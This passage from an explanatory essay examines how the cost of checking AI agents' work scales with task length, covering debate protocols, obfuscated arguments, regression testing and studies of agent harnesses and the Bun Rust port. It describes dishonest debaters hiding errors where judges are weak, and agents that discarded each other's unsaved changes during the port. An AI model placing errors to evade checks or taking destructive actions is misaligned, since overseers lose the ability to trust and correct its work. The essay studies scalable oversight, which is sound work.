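The steps themselves can also get harder. The research group EleutherAI had GPT-3, a 2020 model, evaluate nested arithmetic expressions one operation at a time. Writing out the steps raised accuracy from 15% to 66% with one level of nesting, from 4% to 39% with two, and from under 2% to 17% with three. If each level added the same amount of equally hard work, accuracy would have fallen from 66% to 44% and then 29%, so it fell faster than compounding errors alone would explain. One likely reason is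 that GPT-3 had to copy out the rest of the expression correctly at every step. In a second task, where each function called several others, accuracy with splitting fell from 22% to under 6% and then to under 1%.

GPT-3 is far weaker than current models. A later model did much better on Meyerson and colleagues' million-step puzzle, but every step there received an input of the same size. The steps of an argument usually don't, because a late step may depend on most of what came before.

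### Debate

Barnes used the example of choosing a travel destination to contrast debate with delegating every subtask. In debate, two models each propose a destination and criticise the other's proposal, so a person doesn't have to examine every consideration. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way of supervising AI.

In the version that splits arguments, a debate works like this:

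1. One model gives an answer and supports it with a few subclaims that together imply it.
2. The other model picks the subclaim it thinks is false.
3. The first model supports that subclaim with smaller ones, and the two repeat the process until they disagree about something simple enough for the judge to settle.

If the answer is false and the subclaims imply it, at least one subclaim must be false. An opponent who always picks a false one will therefore reach a false statement that the judge can recognise. The judge's work grows with the depth of the tree, so it increases only slightly as the argument gets larger. When each claim splits into two, an argument that rests on 1,024 basic claims takes ten rounds, and one twice as large takes eleven. A judge who read every claim in the smaller argument would have to read 2,047.

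*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this could matter for capable models. A model's own reasoning may be short, while a version that people can follow might be too long even for the model to write out. Debate uses the short version to guide one path through the long one. In a talk called *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman says the aim is to trace every answer that people rely on back to something a person fully understands.

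#### Repairs to the rules

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with human debaters and judges, and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to exploit them. Some exploits depended on splitting an argument into subclaims. A debater could make several true subclaims that misleadingly suggested a false conclusion, as in the argument about the film banned in China. An opponent who had to attack one subclaim could not find a false one. Barnes and Christiano therefore let the opponent dispute whether the subclaims supported the answer.

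A dishonest debater could also use a word in one sense early in the debate and in another sense later. Under the new rules, the organisers save a copy of the debater at each statement, which is easy when the debater is an AI model. The opponent can then question that copy, which has no information about which branch the debate has followed since. This cross-examination checks a global property, that the debater means the same thing throughout, without anyone reading the whole argument.

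The debates also needed a rule for judging probabilities. If the honest debater correctly says a claim is 98% likely and the dishonest one says 99.99%, a judge who simply picks the better forecast will favour the dishonest debater whenever the claim turns out true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano replaced winning and losing with a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

### Obfuscated arguments

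Barnes and Christiano had no rule that fixed the last problem they found. A dishonest debater can often build a large argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate, which they call an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be a product of smaller primes, although nobody has published the factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and supports this with the subclaims that it has none below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one subclaim must be false, but the honest debater would have to know roughly where the factors are to say which. A debater who could always answer that question could find the factors by repeating it for different values of *X*. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind.

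In their experiments, though, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, including ones about an iceberg and a ball on a string. The debater doesn't need to know where the error is. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues that the subclaim implies the answer, and then does the same for the subclaim. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or can rely on several false assumptions that together support almost anything.

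Honest arguments look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano partly expanded two honest arguments, and each had around 30 claims with less than half the tree complete. The largest disagreement over the probability of a basic claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. To rule for the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

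Small doubts about individual steps compound, as errors do. If an argument has 100 steps, each 99% likely to be right, and the doubts are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of holding. A judge who examined any one step would still be right to accept it.

Random checks don't help much if a single error can ruin the argument. To have a 90% chance of finding one bad step, the judge has to check 90 steps out of 100, or 900 out of 1,000. If a wrong argument must have errors in at least 5% of its steps, 45 random checks give the same 90% chance at any length. Barnes and Christiano conclude that without a debater to point out flaws, people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. Probabilistically checkable proofs avoid this problem by turning one error into many, but they need a formal statement.

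They believe that many important decisions have no small or robust argument. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident from years of experience and still be unable to write down steps that would convince an outsider. That could easily be true of the advice on the billing migration, since an experienced manager may sense that customers will leave but be unable to show why.

#### Errors placed where the checker is weak

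The discussion so far has assumed that errors fall at random. Suppose a checker catches 95% of errors on 90 of an argument's 100 steps, but only 20% on the other ten, which need specialist knowledge. An error that is equally likely to be in any step gets past the checker 12.5% of the time. If a system places its error on one of the ten weak steps, the error gets through 80% of the time. A test with random errors would therefore give the company far too much confidence in the checker.

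A longer argument makes the difference larger, because the weakest of 200 steps is usually weaker than the weakest of 100. Even if the system has no plan to deceive anyone, training that rewards arguments for convincing judges makes the errors they recognise rarer and leaves the ones they miss. Extra judges of the same kind would miss the same kinds of errors.

#### Debating probabilities

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proposed a protocol called prover-estimator debate that deals with part of the problem. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other model, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

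In the 100-step example with a hidden error, the estimator can give every subclaim a 99% probability of being true. The prover can't reliably improve on any of these estimates, because it doesn't know where the error is either. So, unlike in ordinary debate, the prover doesn't benefit when nobody can find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses, whereas earlier protocols could require the honest side to solve an intractable problem.

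The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion. The 100-step argument isn't stable, because it has a 37% chance of holding if each step is 99% likely to hold, and a 90% chance if each step is 99.9% likely. A true conclusion could therefore still lose if its only argument is long and fragile. This is safer than accepting a false conclusion, but the protocol doesn't help with the decisions that worried Barnes and Christiano most.

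The result is also about idealised debaters. It doesn't establish that training would produce models that use the winning strategies, or that people could judge the final claims accurately enough. Ought's judges disagreed about single steps, which is a reason to doubt that people could judge accurately enough.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Many proposals for supervising AI rest on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. He also says that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to code, while anybody can quickly see whether it works. The second example is less convincing, because a site can appear to work and still contain serious faults, like the ones FM-Agent found in tested code.

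Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people couldn't check an AI system's contributions to safety research. Christiano thinks this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He writes that in research and development, checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He states this mostly without argument, as a summary of practical experience. Everyday cases support him. For example, reviewing a scientific paper takes less time than writing one.

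Jan Leike, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, adds that reviewers don't have to find the problems themselves. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large program, but they can much more easily confirm or dismiss a possible bug that a second model points out. The reviewer's work then depends on how many problems the second model reports. If it reports false alarms at a constant rate per step, that work is proportional to the length of the task. This kind of review fails on obfuscated arguments, because the second model can't find the error either.

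#### Wentworth's doubts

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks this disagreement explains most of the differences between his views on AI and Christiano's. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers things he has bought, such as his keyboard, refrigerator and water bottle. He expects that if he researched any of them at length, he would usually find it worse than it needed to be, in ways he hadn't known to look for and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects the same problem when people delegate research to AI, since they often don't know what they want or what to look for. Splitting the work among many levels of assistants would repeat the problem at each level.

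The discussion below his post includes the example of a company whose product works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. One worker builds a spare connector as well as he can, but the product launches and fails. He still can't tell whether he did his job properly, because finding out which part failed would be a large and expensive project. Another example is a contractor who delivers a large piece of code. Formal tools could check the code in principle, but stating exactly what the customer wants would take at least as much work as writing it.

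Commenters objected. One argued that buyers have limited time, so a purchase can be worth making even if a long investigation would have found a better product. Another divided work that is hard to check into two kinds. The first is work that the reviewer can see is unclear, in which case they can ask for a simpler version. The second, more dangerous kind is work that the reviewer confidently misjudges, which this commenter thinks is rare when the reviewer is good.

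There is some evidence that misplaced confidence isn't rare among non-experts. *AGISF Week 4* describes a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which non-experts supervised a chatbot that answered multiple-choice questions. The non-experts mostly succeeded but were highly confident in some wrong answers.

#### Time and missed errors

Much of this dispute is about two different quantities, because Christiano's claim mainly concerns effort and Wentworth's examples mainly concern missed errors. If checking always takes a tenth as long as doing the work, delegation saves time whenever the agent succeeds more than 10% of the time, by the formula *V* < *pH*. Wentworth can buy a refrigerator in an afternoon, far less time than he would need to build one, but he still ends up with a worse one than he could have had. Both men can be right about the same product, but a company that counted only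 review hours would side with Christiano because it would not be measuring missed errors.

Wentworth and Christiano disagree about how often missed errors matter. Wentworth puts the probability that Christiano is basically right close to zero, but he thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully delegate most AI alignment research. He doesn't expect delegation to work in the usual case.

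Whether people or models can judge steps reliably probably depends on the field. *Can we safely automate alignment research* separates research that people can evaluate relatively easily from conceptual research, and describes the hope that AI systems could do much of the first kind and use it to help with the second. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) illustrates the worry about conceptual work with the 2021 debates between Yudkowsky and Christiano over how suddenly AI would advance. Many people who read both sides remained confused about who was right, although evaluating an argument should have been easier than producing one. If AI systems produce arguments like these, readers will find them reasonable but won't know whether they are correct.

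The company can easily check only part of the advice on the billing migration. A reviewer can check the claims about salaries and call volumes in minutes. The estimate of how many customers will leave is a matter of judgement, and the reviewer may accept it because nothing about it looks wrong.

If people or models judge every step of an argument, the number of judgements grows in proportion to the number of steps, *n*. Keeping the whole argument equally reliable as it gets longer raises this growth to *n* log *n*, as with voting, provided the judges' errors are independent. Debate reduces the judge's work to the depth of the tree of subclaims, which grows as log *n*, as long as one debater can find a false subclaim at every level. When neither can, the judge has to check nearly every step, so the work again grows in proportion to *n*.

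## Repairs and repeated checks during long runs

The counts so far mostly include each check only once, but in a long run a later change can invalidate an earlier check. For example, if the agent in the billing migration corrects the table of customer numbers from step 3, everything it converted with the old table may be wrong, and the reviewer has to check those steps again.

Engineers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work. The simplest protection is to rerun every test after every step. If each step adds one test, the first step needs one test run, the second needs two, and so on, for a total of *n*(*n* + 1)/2 runs over *n* steps. That makes 820 runs for 40 steps and 80,200 for 400, or nearly a hundred times as many runs for ten times as many steps.

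Computers can do much of this repeated checking. If each test takes a second, the 400-step task needs about 22 hours of computing. If a person needs ten minutes per check, as in the invented example at the start, repeating all the checks takes 137 hours for 40 steps and more than 13,000 hours for 400.

### Rerunning only what a change affects

Test selection avoids most of these runs. While each test runs, a tool records every file or function that the test uses. After a change, the tool looks up which tests used the changed part and reruns only those. If each change affects *d* tests, *n* steps need about *d* × *n* runs. With five affected tests per step, that is 200 runs for 40 steps and 2,000 for 400.

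The number *d* varies a lot between steps. In the migration, all 37 steps after step 3 may use the table, while most other steps affect only the next one. A repair can also affect later steps indirectly, because a changed output may change the next step's output, and so on. The rechecking can stop wherever a step produces exactly the same output as before. If the corrected table differs from the old one for only two customers, the agent needs to convert only those customers' invoices again.

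Incremental verification applies the same idea to proofs. The verifier stores a proof for each function and its contract. If a programmer changes a function's code but not its contract, only that function needs a new proof, because the proofs about its callers rely only on its contract. If the contract changes, the callers need new proofs too.

Both methods rely on records of dependencies from earlier runs, but a change can make a test use something it didn't use before. Steps can also affect each other without sharing a file, as they do through the bank's daily limit on requests.

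Dependencies are harder to record for agents, because a language model chooses each action with much of the run's history in its context. If a tool records only the files a step opened, it will miss that the step also depends on a note from step 2 that all amounts are in cents. If it instead counts everything in the model's context as a dependency, every step will be recorded as depending on nearly all the earlier ones, and the number of check runs will again grow with the square of the number of steps.

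Engineers therefore combine test selection with occasional full runs. The table assumes five selected tests per step and adds the full runs on top.

| Policy | Test runs for 40 steps | Test runs for 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything after every step | 820 | 80,200 |
| Rerun only the selected tests | 200 | 2,000 |
| Selected tests, plus a full run every ten steps | 300 | 10,200 |
| Selected tests, plus full runs at steps 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on, and at the end | 270 | 3,030 |

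The last policy keeps the number of runs roughly proportional to the length of the task, but it can leave a fault undiscovered for a long time. If step 161 breaks something through an unrecorded dependency, the fault may go unnoticed until the next full run at step 320. By then the agent may have built 159 more steps on it.

### Repairs that come late

Suppose 5% of steps contain a fault. If a local check finds each fault immediately, the reviewer rechecks two steps in a 40-step task and 20 in a 400-step task. Now suppose the only check comes at the end and reveals one fault at a time, and every step after a fault depends on the faulty step. Each repair then invalidates about half the task on average, so the reviewer rechecks about 40 steps in the short task and 4,000 in the long one.

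Repairs can also introduce faults. If each repair has a 20% chance of causing a new fault, one original fault leads to 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 repairs on average. At 50%, the average is two. If longer tasks have more steps that a repair can disturb, the chance of a new fault rises with length, and so does the number of repairs per original fault.

In their November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues found that in 88 failed runs of two multi-agent systems, the first fault that led to the failure came at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, with a mean of 17.9 and a maximum of 126. The median distance was 18 steps in one system, where the median run was 33 steps, and five steps in the other, where the median run was nine. In both systems the median distance was over half the median run length, as the bad case above would predict.

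That comparison is weaker than it looks because the two systems differ in more than length. Wang and colleagues also date the symptom to the moment when the agent delivers its bad result or the run ends, so the distance measures how much work followed the fault in runs that nobody corrected. A good check might have found the fault much sooner.

In 34 of the 95 failed runs, the agent responded to signs of trouble, usually with a new plan or another attempt. None of these responses fully removed the wrong information, and only four removed part of it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so the problem returned in another form. A sample of failures would mostly exclude runs in which a repair succeeded, so these figures are weak evidence of how often repairs work in general.

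An obvious repair is to return the agent to a state saved before the fault. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it after the restart.

They also asked which controls could have observed the fault and reached the information it affected. An independent judge that reads the evidence the working agent ignored would have done both in 74% of the runs, a task contract fixed at the start in 67%, and rechecking beliefs against the real environment in 43%. A language model made these judgements from logs, and nobody has rerun the agents with the controls in place. If the judgements are roughly right, the most useful check is one that rereads old evidence, but that is also the check that has to read more as the run gets longer.

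### How much of its own history a step needs

*Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring *d* for AI agents. The study examined 193 runs, with 4,842 steps in total, on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. For a sample of steps, another language model marked which earlier steps the agent needed for that step. Over the course of a run, the number of earlier steps grew from about 5 to about 30, while the number marked as relevant grew from 1.4 to 3.0.

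Each such need connects one earlier step to one later step, so over a whole run the average number of later steps that rely on a step equals the average number of earlier steps that a step relies on. These figures are therefore a rough estimate of *d*. If every step had needed a fixed share of its history, the figure would have grown from 1.4 to 8.4. The slower growth is good for test selection if the model that did the marking found the real dependencies. However, it marked what a step seemed to need, which may leave out things that would break the step if they changed.

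Agents did almost no checking early in the runs and the most at the end, when faults take more work to fix. Checking took up at most 14% of their output. When Shen and colleagues divided the runs into three equal groups by the share of checking, 36% of the runs in the group with the least checking passed, compared with 74% in the group with the most. This doesn't show that checking caused the success, because an agent stuck on a hard task may never have anything worth checking, while one that finishes early has time to check.

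In their own system, an agent that splits its task must list the results each subtask needs, and a simple program passes those results on once they have been checked. Because the lists may be incomplete, the program also searches for other relevant results. If a check fails, the agent that did the subtask gets the feedback and repairs its work.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system solved 71.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 57.3% for the best single agent. But the experiments compare whole systems and don't show how often the search found a dependency that an agent had failed to declare. Knowing this would help a lot in judging how far test selection can be trusted in agent work.

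### What independent checking costs

Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, tested a system that splits everyday requests, such as revising a slide deck from web research, into up to six subtasks and checks the final result. Of 104 tasks, 95 passed this check the first time, and six of the other nine passed after repair. The benchmark's own scoring, also done by a language model, gave full marks to only 58 tasks. So at least 43 of the 101 results that the system accepted lost marks on the benchmark, and few tasks went to repair partly because the system's check missed faults.

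Tasks with one subtask took 20.6 minutes and 17 tool calls on average, while tasks with five took 117.2 minutes and 156 tool calls. Time and tool calls therefore grew faster than the number of subtasks, but the five-subtask tasks were probably harder at every step, because the system chooses the number of subtasks after reading the request and presumably divides difficult requests more finely. The figures also include the work itself, not only the checking.

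A better comparison is between versions of the system on the same 104 tasks. The final check added 2.2 minutes to an average of 27.6 without splitting, and 15.5 minutes to an average of 38.1 with splitting. The share of tasks that needed repair also rose, from 3.9% to 8.6%. A result assembled from several pieces may take longer to check and repair. A few unusually slow repairs could also produce the difference, so it would take repeated runs to be sure.

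#### Checking after every subtask

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks each subtask before starting the next. A manager, a language model without access to the files, chooses a subtask and writes a contract for it. A second model carries it out, and a third, the auditor, inspects the result but cannot change it. The manager counts a requirement as met only when an audit supports it, so a later failure doesn't send the agent back to the beginning. The table shows results with Qwen 3.7-Plus. Its last column is the product of the two columns before it.

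| Benchmark | Tasks completed, before and after | Tokens compared with the baseline | Auditor's share of the tokens | Auditor's tokens compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | 51.8% and 80.7% | 2.3 times | 19.4% | 0.45 times |
| OSWorld 2.0 (output tokens only) | 2.8% and 8.3% | 3.6 times | 24.8% | 0.89 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% and 77.2% | 0.76 times | 38.1% | 0.29 times |

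On the first two benchmarks, the auditor used about a third of the extra tokens. Most of the rest went to further work, including work redone after a failed audit. On the third, the extra checking saved at least as many tokens as it used. Repair rounds also seem to explain a difference between models. On 17 game-related tasks, the system raised Qwen's average token use from 10.7 to 34.3 million but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 16.5 to 11.1 million. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger model satisfies each contract in fewer attempts.

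The total number of audit reports the manager receives grows quadratically with the number of rounds, because after every round it receives all the reports so far. With 25 rounds, the limit in these experiments, it receives 325 reports, counting repeats, and with 50 rounds it would receive 1,275. The manager used only 2% to 8% of the tokens, so this growth didn't matter at the lengths tested. The other two models receive only the reports that the contract refers to, which is a form of test selection.

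#### Checking ten attempts against the evidence

Independent checking can also mean comparing many attempts at the whole task. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) give ten attempts and the source files to a checker, which is the same model that made the attempts. One part of the system investigates claims on which the attempts differ, and another looks for errors they share. The system then selects the best attempt and revises it.

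Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 49.6 points across five benchmarks with a single attempt and 56.1 with this method. The roughly 26,000 attempts cost over $100,000, or about $4 each, so a task costs around $40 before any checking starts. If the number of attempts per task is fixed, the cost of making them grows only as fast as the cost of a single attempt.

On tasks from banking, law and consulting, 34% of the values that all ten attempts agreed on were wrong, and voting can't find such errors. The checker never rejected a correct value that all ten attempts shared, but it missed many wrong ones. In about 70% of these misses, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came in a later step. A reviewer who rechecks only the repaired step of a migration can likewise miss an error in a later step.

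### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, AI agents took 11 days to translate Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript software, into the programming language Rust. Bun had consisted mainly of 535,496 lines in another language, Zig. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains that Bun suffered from crashes and memory leaks, and that Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. His account is detailed, but he has an interest in the result, since he created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.

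#### Dividing the work

The port had 1,448 files, and translating each one was a step with a clear input (the Zig file) and output (the Rust file). Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, which Claude wrote up as a guide. Other agents went through the program's data structures and proposed how long each field's memory should last. These two documents specified most of the interfaces before translation began. After a trial with three files, the agents translated the rest. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. That makes four jobs per file and 5,792 in total, so the number of jobs grows in proportion to the number of files.

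The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports that the rewrite cost roughly $165,000, which is about $114 per file for writing and checking together.

Two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with each other. Several worked in the same copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded everyone's unsaved changes. A contract for a single file would not have covered this dependency. Sumner banned the commands and split the work across four copies with 16 agents each.

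None of the code worked at this stage. More groups of agents fixed the compiler errors, got the main commands to run, and repaired failures until the whole test suite passed. The Rust compiler did much of the rechecking. It checks how each function uses memory against the declared types of the functions it calls, so an error message usually points to a particular place in the code.

#### What the tests covered

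Bun's test suite contains about a million assertions, which are conditions the program must satisfy. The tests are written in TypeScript and check what Bun does when it runs them, so they work whatever language Bun itself is written in. The team could therefore run the same tests on the old and new versions, and an agent could rerun them after a repair without asking anyone.

The tests reveal less about what happens inside the program. The Zig version had the same tests, and on every change the team ran them with a tool that detects memory errors, yet Bun still had bugs that crashed programs or leaked memory. Passing the suite could show that the new version behaved like the old one in the tested cases, but not that it was free of such bugs.

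The reviewing agents found some of these faults. In one case, the new code called an outside library to close a connection, which the library would do slightly later. Rust freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked reasonable. The reviewer saw only the changed lines, but it found the fault because it knew how the library behaved.

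#### What one supervisor could not check

The port added over a million lines. At ten lines a minute, a person would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks, to read them. Sumner instead watched the agents' output for problems and, when something went wrong, changed the instructions that produced the code rather than the code itself. He therefore focused on kinds of mistakes, whose number may grow much more slowly than the number of files. He also read the translation guide, which was worthwhile because a wrong rule there could have spread to hundreds of files.

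He could not check that the reviewers were catching most of the faults. The reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code. Their separate contexts keep a reviewer from adopting the author's reasoning, but they don't give the reviewer different knowledge.

#### Faults after the port

Sumner expected some faults to remain. In The Register's *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*, he says that Rust doesn't catch leaks from holding on to memory too long, or problems when JavaScript code calls back into Bun mid-operation. According to *2026 W20* (2026), a weekly summary of changes to Bun, the team added a check in mid-May for aliasing bugs, in which two parts of a program use the same memory in conflicting ways. Sumner reports 11 rounds of security review after the team adopted the new code, each followed by repairs.

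Bun's release notes don't show how many faults came from the port. The notes for version 1.4.1, the first update after the release that contained the Rust code, list 202 fixed issues. But Bun says the previous release had fixed over 2,900 issues since version 1.3.0, so the product already had a steady stream of bug reports. Some of the 202 may also be old faults that the agents translated faithfully. Outside evidence is partly favourable. Prisma, a company that runs Bun for its customers, tested a program whose memory use grew past 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds in the old version. In an early Rust build, its memory use stayed below about 118 megabytes for 4,096 rounds.

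Somebody could settle the question fairly easily by taking each fault reported since the port and running the same program on the last Zig version. If the fault doesn't appear there, the port (or a later change) probably introduced it. Without a count of such faults, the port shows that a team can check a million lines with very little human reading, but not how many errors got through as a result.

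The port is also a favourable case because, as with the C compiler, the agents had a working program to compare their own with.

### What a growth rate would require

None of these studies was designed to measure how the cost of checking grows with the length of a task. Shen and colleagues looked at how runs changed as they went on, Zheng and colleagues compared tasks of different difficulty, and the Bun port was a single task. Ma and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues reported costs per benchmark, but the benchmarks differ in much more than length.

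The two data points from Shen and colleagues, 1.4 relevant earlier steps out of 5 and 3.0 out of 30, are too few to show how the number of relevant steps grows in longer runs. For a step with 300 predecessors, a logarithmic curve through both points predicts about five relevant steps, a power law about eight, and a straight line about 20. The straight line would eventually make the total number of dependencies grow quadratically, while the logarithmic curve would keep it close to linear.

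An experiment could test whether checking can be split into local steps by giving agents the same kind of task at several lengths, with steps of similar difficulty. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* already used this design to measure success rates. To measure checking, researchers would also have to count the check runs, the repairs, the steps each repair invalidated, the tokens and the minutes of human attention. They would need to plant faults and keep the share of missed ones the same at every length. Otherwise a method could seem efficient on long tasks only because it checked them less.

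The number of runs needed depends on how small a difference in growth must be detected. Going from 20 to 80 steps multiplies the cost by 4 if growth is linear, by 4.6 with the COCOMO II exponent of 1.10, and by 16 if growth is quadratic. A few runs at each length would be enough to recognise quadratic growth. If the cost of individual runs typically differs from the average by half, telling 4 from 4.6 takes about a hundred runs at each length.

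Repeating every check after every step makes the amount of checking grow with the square of the number of steps, *n*. Repeating only the *d* checks that each step affects reduces this to *d* × *n*, which is linear as long as *d* stays constant and the dependencies are known. Repairs add work that grows linearly if each fault is found within a few steps, and quadratically if faults are found one at a time at the end.
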